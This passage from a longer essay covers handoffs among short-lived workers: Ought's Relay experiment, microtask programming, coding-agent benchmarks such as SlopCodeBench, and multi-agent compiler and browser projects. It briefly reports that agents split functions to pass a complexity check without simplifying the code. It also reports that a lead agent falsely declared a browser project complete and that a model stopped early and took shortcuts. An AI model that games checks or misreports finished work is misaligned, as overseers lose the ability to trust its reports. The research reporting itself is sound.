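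The main cause was therefore poor local control of voltage. The swing between regions contributed indirectly, because the remedy used up some of the margin. The whole grid shares one frequency, so a single running total can correct it, but voltage varies from place to place and nearby plants have to control it. Operators could see that voltages were high, but the readings didn't show the level at which each plant would disconnect. The panel found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Many small solar installations also disconnected, and the panel could only estimate how much power they had supplied.

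The panel recommended better monitoring and damping of oscillations, and closer data sharing between operators. Digital Substation reports that investigators had too few synchronised sensors to reconstruct the oscillations fully. But much of the advice concerns fast equipment inside Spain, such as plants that adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, protection settings that keep plants connected longer, and emergency systems that can handle a rapid voltage rise.

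## A programming relay with ten-minute workers

In the autumn of 2018, Ben Goldhaber of Ought, a non-profit that does AI alignment research, ran an experiment called Relay in which programmers took over one another's unfinished work every ten minutes. It tested how much people can do together when none of them stays long enough to learn the whole job.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored cognition* is any scheme in which many small, mostly independent tasks add up to a long piece of reasoning. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. Somebody has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of thinking time.

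The strongest form of the hypothesis is that people can split any cognitive task into self-contained pieces that take about ten minutes each. A piece is self-contained if somebody can do it without knowing the wider task. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem would not even need to know that the problem is about physics. The pieces would then be like Hora's subassemblies.

Ought wanted to know this because machine learning can imitate what people do in short, explicit steps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed building capable AI systems by combining many copies of such an imitator, then training a new system to match the whole group. A commenter on the experiment explains that the time limit is there largely because it is much easier to collect many samples of ten minutes' work than samples of ten years' work. If the hypothesis is true, a developer who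 uses only short-lived workers loses little except efficiency.

### Forty problems, four solutions

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the design. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

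The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, and 25 of these had chains of more than five people. They put in 48 hours altogether and solved four problems. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The score partly reflects how thinly the players spread their effort. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, so even a relay that wasted no time would have left some of the harder problems unfinished. The score also leaves out near misses. After thirteen turns on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the players had an answer that was wrong only in the eighth decimal place. The relay worked well on Prize Strings, where the players built quickly on one another's code and had the answer in three turns.

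Each player had a short task and, like an AI coding agent that inherits only a workspace, knew of earlier work only through the document and the code. They all still wanted the group to solve the problem, so their objective extended beyond their own tasks. The record persisted, but nobody was assigned to review it, and nobody stayed with a problem from start to finish.

### One wrong line in a chain of 41

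The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. The task was to count the step numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits. The players' program used a *bitmask*, a row of ten flags, to record which digits had appeared so far. The flag for the first digit should have started switched on, but one line switched it off, and that line was still there when the last player finished.

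The mistake was hard to notice because it affects only numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. A number that starts with 4, for example, has to pass through 4 again on its way between 0 and 9, and the program then sets the flag. If the rest of the code was right, the final count was about 8% too low. That count would have looked reasonable, and Project Euler reports only that an answer is wrong.

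The error was as large on the day it entered the code as it was at the end, so it was not a slow effect building up between modules. One person with an hour could have read the program through and found it. The bug survived because each player had to understand the problem, then the method, then the code before suspecting any particular line, and lost this understanding when the turn ended. If tracing the fault takes 25 minutes, none of the 41 ten-minute turns is long enough to do it. Tempus likewise lost his progress on a watch whenever he was interrupted.

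A better record could have made the longer turn unnecessary. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, qualifies, so a correct program gives a count of one, while the faulty line would have made it zero. A player could have worked out this test by hand and left it in the code, where all later players would have seen that something was wrong with the counting. Ought lists tests for parts of a problem among three strategies that seemed to help. It also reports that players found it hard to be confident that code inherited from strangers had no bugs.

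### Notes that took the whole turn to read

One of the players later described finding a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player needed all ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Progress came most easily when an earlier player had left a definite job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Such a test is very weakly linked to the rest of the program, because it takes in a number and returns a yes or no. The player adds that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

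The growth of the notes is closer to a slow effect. Suppose each player adds as much text as the next one can read in half a minute. No single addition does noticeable harm, but the twenty-first player needs the whole turn for reading, and the twenty before have already spent 95 of their 200 minutes on it. The chain therefore never gets more than 105 minutes of actual work, however many people join. As with the stray files in the insurance firm, the small effects add up because nothing offsets them.

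This slow variable, by contrast, was easy to see, since anyone who opens a ten-page document knows at once that it's too long. But a player who spent the turn shortening it would make no progress on the problem. Ought found that a group does well only if its members make small contributions and improve the next person's position, and that most people needed several attempts to get a feel for this. So at first the players behaved rather like workers with myopic objectives, although they all wanted the group to succeed.

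Players marked their notes with square brackets and struck out dead ends so that others could tell what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, several players used their turns to clean up the document and write out next steps. Another commenter suggested having every *n*th player do only this. In the example above, if every fifth player served as a ten-minute periodic reviewer and cut the notes back to one minute's reading, the other four would have 33 minutes for the problem out of every 50, and the chain could go on indefinitely.

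*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) found that handoffs between people can slow learning very little. Ten chains of eight people played ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. The chains improved at about the same rate as people who played alone with unlimited lives. When one player did badly, the chain often recovered with the next player, because the message was still there.

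Over eight generations, the typical message grew from two sentences to six, so reading it never took long. The players also started each game from the beginning, so they inherited advice but no half-finished product with a hidden fault. They earned a bonus for the next player's performance as well as their own, which works like the exit charge in the workshop.

An editor who shortens the notes may cut something that a later player needs. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss in AI models working out the hidden rules of small artificial worlds. In a chain of eight agents that passed on 300-character notes, the last agent did about as well as a single agent with a full memory did on its fourth attempt. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and its own single attempt. When the writer could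 also read the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the worlds where it was largest. The human relay players also had the full record, but a person can't read ten pages and make use of them in ten minutes. An AI system can, so the notes hinder AI relays less than they hindered the human players.

### The dispute over the result

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person at these problems. They did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and they think players might improve with practice. The volunteers also varied widely in skill, and Ought notes that some could not have solved the problems even without a time limit. Goldhaber later wrote that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the failures, and that there isn't much to conclude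 about the larger question.

Critics of factored cognition go further, arguing that the relay confirms what anyone who has worked in a company already knows, that people are bad at dividing up thinking. One critic heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually somebody would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. That would mean that even the successes didn't come from dividing the work. But the players on Prize Strings did use each other's work, so this can't be the full explanation.

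Defenders reply that strangers with ten minutes each are a poor model of AI systems. Copies of one system would have no rivalries, and a developer could work out a good procedure once and give it to all of them, while each new human player has to learn it. One defender predicted trouble before anybody played, guessing that a hard problem might need about 1,500 players, though he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns. The two sides disagree about whether the difficulty comes from splitting the work at all or from splitting it so finely among untrained people. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Goldhaber kept every turn short.

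Ought's other experiments give the critics some support. Participants used a program called Mosaic to break a question into a tree of subquestions, each of which somebody could answer without seeing the rest. The participants came from a small and fairly stable group, and could agree on strategies. Even so, reading comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The limit of 90 seconds per piece may explain part of the delay. Ought thought this limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on how much text a person could read and write.

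By the following year, Ought had switched from asking people to solve problems in pieces to asking them to judge experts' answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that one reason was that interesting problems needed "extremely large trees of work". Judging turned out to need large trees too. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

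### Tasks that someone else has cut

Relay players had to find self-contained pieces while the clock was running. In *microtask programming*, a designer and a software tool do most of this work beforehand. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, by Aghayi and LaToza, compared it with ordinary programming. In four-hour sessions, 28 developers worked on the server code for the same online shop. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools. The rest worked in two crowds of seven, each developer seeing only one function at a time.

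A member of the crowd had up to 15 minutes per microtask to pick one behaviour from the function's description that nobody had yet programmed, write a test for it and then write the code. Other members reviewed 224 contributions and rejected 89.

| | Working alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that worked at the end, out of 39 | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Working behaviours per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
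| Minutes until a developer finished a first task | 164 | 44 |
| Lines of test code per person | 0.5 | 97 |
| Reviewers' rating of the code, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The crowds got through more than five times as much work with seven times as many people, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. Dividing the work meant that each person achieved about a quarter less per hour, and only 54% of the code that people submitted remained at the end, because others had changed or replaced the rest. But this loss is modest compared with Relay, where 41 people failed at a job that would probably have taken one person about an hour.

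Some of the advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the crowd's first tasks were much smaller (about seven lines of code against 51) and its members wrote their first line only 13 minutes sooner. Aghayi and LaToza also compared the crowds with individuals rather than with ordinary teams of seven, which would lose time to coordination too, so the experiment doesn't show that microtasks are better than normal teamwork.

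The crowd's members also worked on the project for longer than the relay players. Their tasks were short, but they stayed for the whole session and did about 32 microtasks each, so they could remember what they had learned about the shop. They could also ask one another questions. Most importantly, the experimenters had already divided the shop's server into nine parts and described what each should do. For an industrial project that used the same approach, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks on this preparation, and six workers then wrote the program in four weeks. Some of the preparation was design work that any team would have needed to do.

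The experimenters had thus settled the links between the functions before the crowd arrived. Workers could write a bad function, which a test or a reviewer might catch, but they could do little to change how the functions fitted together. The reviewers rated the crowd's code about as consistent (3.6) as code by people who could see everything (3.5). But a slow problem has little time to develop in four hours of new work. Aghayi and LaToza did not study maintenance, in which developers keep changing a program long after its designers have left, and they knew of no microtask system that could divide maintenance work.

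## Coding agents that inherit only the code, compared with human codebases

AI *coding agents*, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code until they finish a task, now do some software maintenance. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a program when agents extend it step by step, each inheriting only the code.

### Thirty-six programs with growing requirements

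The researchers wrote 36 programming problems and divided them into 196 steps, called *checkpoints*, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent receives a specification and an empty folder, writes a program and stops. At the next, a new session of the same model receives the folder and a specification with further requirements, but nothing from the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agents choose its internal structure. The agents never see the tests.

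These agents have short memories and short tasks. The standard instructions also encourage a short-sighted objective, since they call for a program that meets the current specification, add "That is all you need to do," and leave out that more requirements will follow. The code is a persistent record, but nobody reviews it between checkpoints, and no agent stays for the whole project.

One of the problems is to write a program that searches through source code.

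| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text, or text that fits a regular expression, in Python files |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find patterns in the structure of the code |
| 4 | Select code by more complex rules, and fix it automatically |
| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

Suppose the first agent passes the first checkpoint with one loop that opens every Python file and looks for a piece of text. At the second checkpoint, the quickest change is to add a branch to the loop for each new language. The third introduces placeholders such as $X, which stands for any single piece of code and must match the same text wherever it appears in a pattern. Plain text search can't do this reliably because it doesn't identify where a piece of code begins and ends. The program now needs a parser for each language, a component that works out how code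 is structured. If the first agent kept language handling separate from the search, its successor can add the parsers there. Otherwise the successor must rewrite the loop or add more branches, and the task adds three more languages at the end.

In one actual solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with a branch for every kind of rule. The first specification covers only Python, but it lets each search rule include a list of languages, which an experienced programmer might have taken as a hint that support for others would be needed later.

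### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of code quality. The first starts from a function's *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through it. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. They give each function f a mass that also depends on its length in lines of source code (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

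*Erosion* is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) ÷ (mass of all functions).

For example, a program might have one 36-line function of complexity 12 and three 16-line functions of complexity 3. Their masses are 72, 12, 12 and 12, so the erosion is 72/108, or 0.67.

The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are redundant:

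verbosity = (lines that fit a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) ÷ (all lines).

A line that does both counts once. The researchers defined 137 wasteful patterns, based partly on habits they had seen in agents' code.

Neither measure directly captures coupling between modules. A program could have zero erosion even if every file depended on every other. But high erosion means the next agent will probably have to edit a long function with many branches, where a change for one feature can easily break another.

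### Messier and more expensive programs

None of the 15 models tested solved a problem from the first checkpoint to the last. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2.

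On a problem called forge, the main function that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. In the last version, hand-written code had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, and no session had moved the repeated part into a shared function.

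The 14.8% makes the programs sound worse than they are, because a typical program does most things right but fails at least one test. To pass a checkpoint, a program must pass every hidden test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail all the later ones. GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and at 66.8% it passed all the tests of behaviour that the specification spells out. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes the share of individual tests passed as near saturation for four later models run on 35 of the problems.

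Newer models have barely raised the strict score. The rows for GPT 6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. It did not yet include the successors GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

| Model and reasoning effort | All tests passed | All new tests passed | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
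| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

The best strict score corresponds to 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT 5.5. More reasoning made the code less eroded in both pairs, but it didn't make Opus 5.5's code more correct. The leaderboard gives only an average for each run, so it can't show whether the newer models' programs deteriorate more slowly.

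It is also unclear how much the erosion affects later work. In the original tests, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). But programs grow because they have to do more, and later requirements may be harder, as they are in the code-search problem. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some agents a clean version of the program at each checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted agents to build on their own earlier decisions. They report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark that carries agents' code forward.

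### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer sets of instructions, one listing habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and functions that do everything, and one asking for a plan before any code. With the list of habits, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT 5.3 Codex's from 0.64 to 0.42. But the programs mostly started out better and then deteriorated at about the same rate, except for GPT 5.4's, which improved over the run. The two sets of instructions raised costs by 12% on average. With the list of habits, GPT 5.5's strict score also fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

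An agent reads those instructions once per checkpoint. Chapados and colleagues instead sent it a short message after every turn in which it changed code. In one version, the message was only a reminder. In another, it also included an automatically generated report naming each changed function with a complexity above 6. As in the original benchmark, each checkpoint started a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

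With the complexity report, erosion fell almost to zero for all four models, averaging at most 0.022 at any checkpoint. With the reminder alone, it ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70. Haiku's erosion without any message was about 0.43. The reminder contains no facts about the program or its history, so most of Haiku's erosion can't have come from a lack of memory.

The reporting tool, like the limit on admissions in the shared computer, holds down a quantity that would otherwise drift, and it does this without a long-term goal.

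However, an agent can pass this tool's check without making the program simpler. If it splits the 36-line function in the earlier example into two functions of complexity 6 and 7, erosion drops from 0.67 to zero, although the program still contains all the same decisions. When the researchers merged functions with only one caller back into that caller, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Those three models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so part of the improvement was real.

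Cleaner code didn't make the programs more correct. When agents received both the complexity report and a second report on lines their own tests had skipped, they passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than with the reminder alone (95% interval from 3.6 points fewer to 0.1 more). Other ways of handling missing runs suggest a small loss. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, which their experiment could not test.

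The second report also shows that a check covering only one quantity, when used on its own, raised erosion in three of the four models. The workshop's charge for hard running had a similar gap, because it did nothing to stop a worker from skipping the oiling.

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares repeated changes to programs with two different architectures. Instructions to the coding agent changed the structure of only one of them, while an AI reviewer that considered whether the code in each part belonged together changed both. The architecture that did better on the study's main structural comparison did worse on SlopCodeBench's erosion measure, so which one looks better depends partly on the measure.

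### Notes, full source code and longer sessions

SlopCodeBench shows that programs deteriorate when agents inherit only the code. It doesn't test agents that keep their memory between checkpoints, so it can't show whether memory would have prevented the deterioration. Other experiments from 2026 vary what agents know about earlier work.

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents added functions to established Python libraries over five turns, each in a fresh session. An agent could call functions written in earlier sessions or write the same logic again. Duplicated logic is an example of a slow problem, because both copies pass their tests, but later programmers have to fix every bug twice and the copies may come to behave differently.

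Across eight combinations of models and tools, the share of projects with such a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. A project counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onwards, so a constant 13.8% chance per turn would give about 52% after five turns. The rise therefore doesn't mean that agents duplicated more at each turn. As with the stray files in the insurance firm, duplicates can build up at a small, steady rate if nobody removes them. But the rate at which agents reused their predecessors' functions did fall, from 83.9% at the second turn to 69.1% at the fifth.

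For one model, Qwen3.7-plus, Ma and colleagues varied the information about earlier turns. The code stayed in the folder in every case.

| Information about earlier turns | Earlier sessions' functions reused | Projects with duplicated logic after five turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 89% | 72% |
| A list of functions and what they do | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| The complete source code | 29% | 95% | 70% |

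Giving agents a short list more than doubled reuse, while giving them the complete source code didn't increase it at all. In the main tests, agents opened nearly all of the relevant earlier functions and still rewrote some of them, so access wasn't the problem. But the list came with encouragement to reuse what was on it and the source code didn't, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the information from the effect of the encouragement.

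But the list also led agents to explore less of the original library. Agents that received it read only 35% of the relevant functions, compared with 55% for agents that received nothing, and they reused fewer of them. Because they relied on the list, they were more likely to miss anything it left out.

Some useful facts about a program aren't visible in its current code. *Stratum* (Sehgal, 2026) examined 752 bug fixes in real projects and found that 47% of the pairs of files programmers had changed together had no traceable link through imports or tests. These connections are visible only in the history of changes, much as the observers in the building could measure the leak only by comparing several shifts.

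Sehgal then gave fresh agents eight real bugs to trace. With notes that a different model had written in an earlier session, they found the right file in 21 of 24 attempts. Agents that could only search the code found it in 6. The notes therefore supplied much of what a persistent agent would have remembered, at least for locating a bug.

A longer session can even be a disadvantage. In one test in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta. The researchers then continued that session and also started two fresh ones from the same code. Over the next hour, the old session compared its program with the original 55 times. Of these comparisons, 52 concerned the colouring of code on the screen, which was relevant to only one of the 173 tests the rebuilt program still failed. The old session made no gains, while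 the fresh ones checked many more features and improved within half an hour.

This was a single continued session on one task. On two other tasks the old session kept improving, and the fresh sessions' early lead was only about half a point. Still, the test shows that memory can keep a worker on a goal that no longer matters, which weakens the idea that whoever stays longest understands the whole project best. None of these experiments measured how code ages when an agent keeps its memory through a series of specification changes.

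### Open-source projects

To see whether people do better, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 changes from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per sampled step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per sampled step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
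| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in erosion is large, and it doesn't come only from famous projects with strict maintainers. Average erosion was 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the most popular ones. The sample leaves out abandoned projects, some of which may have become too tangled to continue.

The difference in speed is harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small new program, while two sampled changes to a large old one may be months apart and alter only a tiny part of it. When Chapados and colleagues had agents update established projects to their next release, with only the reminder, average erosion changed by less than 0.001 from about 0.33. Agents may therefore do less visible harm to a large, well-structured program than to one they designed themselves, though a single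 release is a short test.

Erosion rose in only about half of the human projects, so people often hold it steady. The comparison can't show how they do this, because human projects may have long-serving maintainers, reviewers, tests and occasional clean-ups, and the measures don't separate their effects.

### A telephone switch over fifteen years

Code written by people also decays. In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001) studied telephone switch software that more than 10,000 developers had worked on over fifteen years. They call code *decayed* if it is harder to change than it should be. Most of their evidence comes from one part of the system, with about 2,500 files in 100 folders. They call each folder a module.

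A well-structured program lets a developer make most changes in one place. The share of changes to this part of the system that touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Changes that touched many files also tended to take more effort, although the data on effort covered only 54 features.

Eick and colleagues also looked at which modules developers changed together, a fairly direct measure of coupling. In 1988 the modules formed two main clusters, one of 11 and one of 26, and a change in one cluster seldom required a change in the other. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, was 6.4. It fell to 3.8 within a year and to 3.6 by 1996, when no separate clusters were visible on the researchers' map. Simon and Ando's theorem assumes that the links between modules are fixed, but the developers' work gradually strengthened them.

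New requirements can force such changes. The telephone system was originally designed for phones that stayed in one place, but it later had to support mobile phones. The code-search program, designed for Python, had the same difficulty when it had to handle C++. A far-sighted developer might have prepared for other programming languages, but mobile networks would have been much harder to foresee.

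This case counts against the idea that keeping people who remember a project's history is enough to prevent slow decay. The developers could remember earlier work, and they had a detailed log of changes, code inspections and system tests. But Eick and colleagues don't report how long individual developers stayed, and they list staff turnover as a risk factor, so we can't tell from this case how one persistent decision-maker would have done.

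Their analysis of faults gives some evidence on turnover. The number of developers who had worked on a module didn't help predict its later faults once the researchers accounted for the size and timing of changes. Large recent changes predicted faults best, and code had about a third fewer faults than otherwise similar code that was one year newer. The researchers suggest that strong programming standards may have reduced the effect of having many developers, which would mean that the standards provided some of the benefit one would otherwise expect from long service.

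A change in who owned the code complicates this result. At first, each developer in one of the organisations owned particular modules, so every module had a custodian, but a new feature required the owners of all the affected modules to cooperate. Later, each developer owned a feature and changed whichever modules it needed, which gave one person a view across modules until the feature was finished. The study doesn't measure which arrangement slowed decay more.

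The decay was also moderate. Eick and colleagues found no "dramatic, widespread decay", and developers could still add features after fifteen years. Part of the increase in multi-file changes may reflect the program's growth. The researchers saw signs that maintenance done only to make the code easier to change could slow the decay.

### Teams that write code with AI

In most companies, people who remember the code's history still direct coding agents and review their work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. Adopters added 1.84 times as many lines of code, and their code was about 9% more complex even after the researchers adjusted for its greater size.

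The study estimates that accumulated complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers slow later development. Complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the whole gain in speed. An extra 9% is far below that, but larger programs are more complex anyway, and these projects were growing faster.

Three of the same researchers later studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of *pull requests* (proposed changes that colleagues can review before the code joins the main program) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer, and the typical pull request also became larger.

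The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures don't capture maintainability. Developers usually reverse a change because somebody has noticed a problem. The duplicated logic that Ma and colleagues counted passes its tests, so nobody has an immediate reason to reverse it. The two field studies don't contradict each other, since one measured complexity and the other mainly measured problems that show up soon after a change. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI help.

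The same company's engineers now examine less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company still has people who remember the whole system, but they can't catch a slow effect in code they never look at, and each reviewer has about twice as many pull requests to handle.

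Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated gain in older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Accumulated complexity might explain the difference, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

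## Teams of AI agents on projects lasting days or weeks

In SlopCodeBench, agents worked one at a time and inherited only the code. In early 2026, engineers at two companies had teams of agents build large programs over a week or more. These agents also inherited tests or notes, and in one project other agents planned their work.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser written by agents at Cursor, the company that makes the AI code editor.

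| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 16 | Hundreds at once |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens (word fragments) |
| One worker's session | One task, under three hours on average | One task |
| Stored between sessions | Code and its history, tests, progress notes, claims on tasks | Code and its history, workers' reports, planners' notes |
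| Who assigned work | Nobody; agents chose their own | Planner agents |
| Result | 100,000 lines that can compile Linux | Over a million lines; an imperfect but mostly working browser |

The estimate of three hours per session assumes that all 16 agents worked day and night, for a total of about 5,400 hours across nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session cost about $10.

### The compiler

Whenever a session ended, a short program started a new one in an empty workspace. The new agent copied the code, read the notes on the current state, and claimed a task by writing a small file that the other agents could see. When it finished, it merged its change with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. Its memory and task were short, but its instructions were to keep improving the code until the compiler was perfect, so its objective extended beyond its own session.

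The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most standard test suites. The compiler expert Chris Lattner likened it to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The code it produces is still less efficient than what GCC, a standard free compiler, produces with all optimizations turned off.

At first the work divided easily, because each agent could pick a different failing test from suites of hundreds. Near the end, new features started to break old ones. Carlini responded by running the tests automatically on every change and enforcing them more strictly, so that changes that broke existing code could not enter the shared version.

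This didn't fully solve the problem. When Carlini later tried to fix the compiler's remaining faults, new features and bug fixes still often broke something else. Tests can block a bad change, but the agents still had to find a change that worked, and they increasingly failed to.

Agents would also spend hours running every test if nobody stopped them, so Carlini added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent has its own random sample, which stays the same between runs so that the agent can tell when its own change has broken something. If 16 agents each run a random 10%, together they cover about 81% of the tests.

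The agents got stuck when they began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either works or doesn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection. An agent could find a single bad file among 64 in six rounds by repeatedly giving half of the remaining files back to GCC and testing again. This let each agent work on different bugs in different files.

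Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Halving can miss such a pair because the two files may end up in different halves, which then both work, so Carlini's team of agents also needed *delta debugging*, which searches for the smallest combination that still fails.

Agents also wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates, another to review the design and restructure the code, and a third to maintain the documentation.

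Carlini stayed for the whole project, though no AI agent did. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, and he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He had also given the same project to earlier Claude models. The compiler therefore shows that nearly 2,000 short-lived agents can build something large when a person tracks their mistakes, but not that they could have built it without Carlini.

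### The browser and its lead agent

Cursor's engineers first gave all the agents equal status. Each agent claimed tasks in a shared file, which it had to lock before editing. Some forgot to unlock it, and 20 agents got only as much done as one to three normally would. The engineers then removed the lock and rejected any edit based on an outdated version of the file. This worked better, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for hard problems or for features that ran through the whole browser.

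In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the engineers' next design, in which one agent wrote a plan, a lead agent carried it out with workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents on a wrong course often stayed on it until the next round. The engineers therefore had the lead agent do the planning as well and run continuously.

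That lead agent came close to being a persistent agent in charge of everything. It paused at random, stopped other agents, did the workers' coding itself, created only a few narrow tasks, and announced that the project was complete when it wasn't. The engineers had already tried to prevent drift by having the agent rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, summarise its memory when it was nearly full, and receive reminders of its goal.

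Lin thinks the agent had too many jobs. The final design supports this explanation, because it also has a long-running agent at the top, the *root planner*, which is responsible for the whole goal but writes no code. The root planner can hand part of the browser to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. Each worker sees only its own task, and ends by sending its planner a report on what it did, what it found and any concerns. The planner can then change its plans without tracking the work itself.

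Agents still seem to drift more the longer they run. In the first report, Lin writes that the system needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". This fits the GPT-6.1 Sol session that spent an hour on screen colours while fresh sessions made progress. Drift also varies by model. Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept its focus better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor says that models can now stay coherent for much longer than in earlier experiments, so drift may become a weaker objection to persistent agents.

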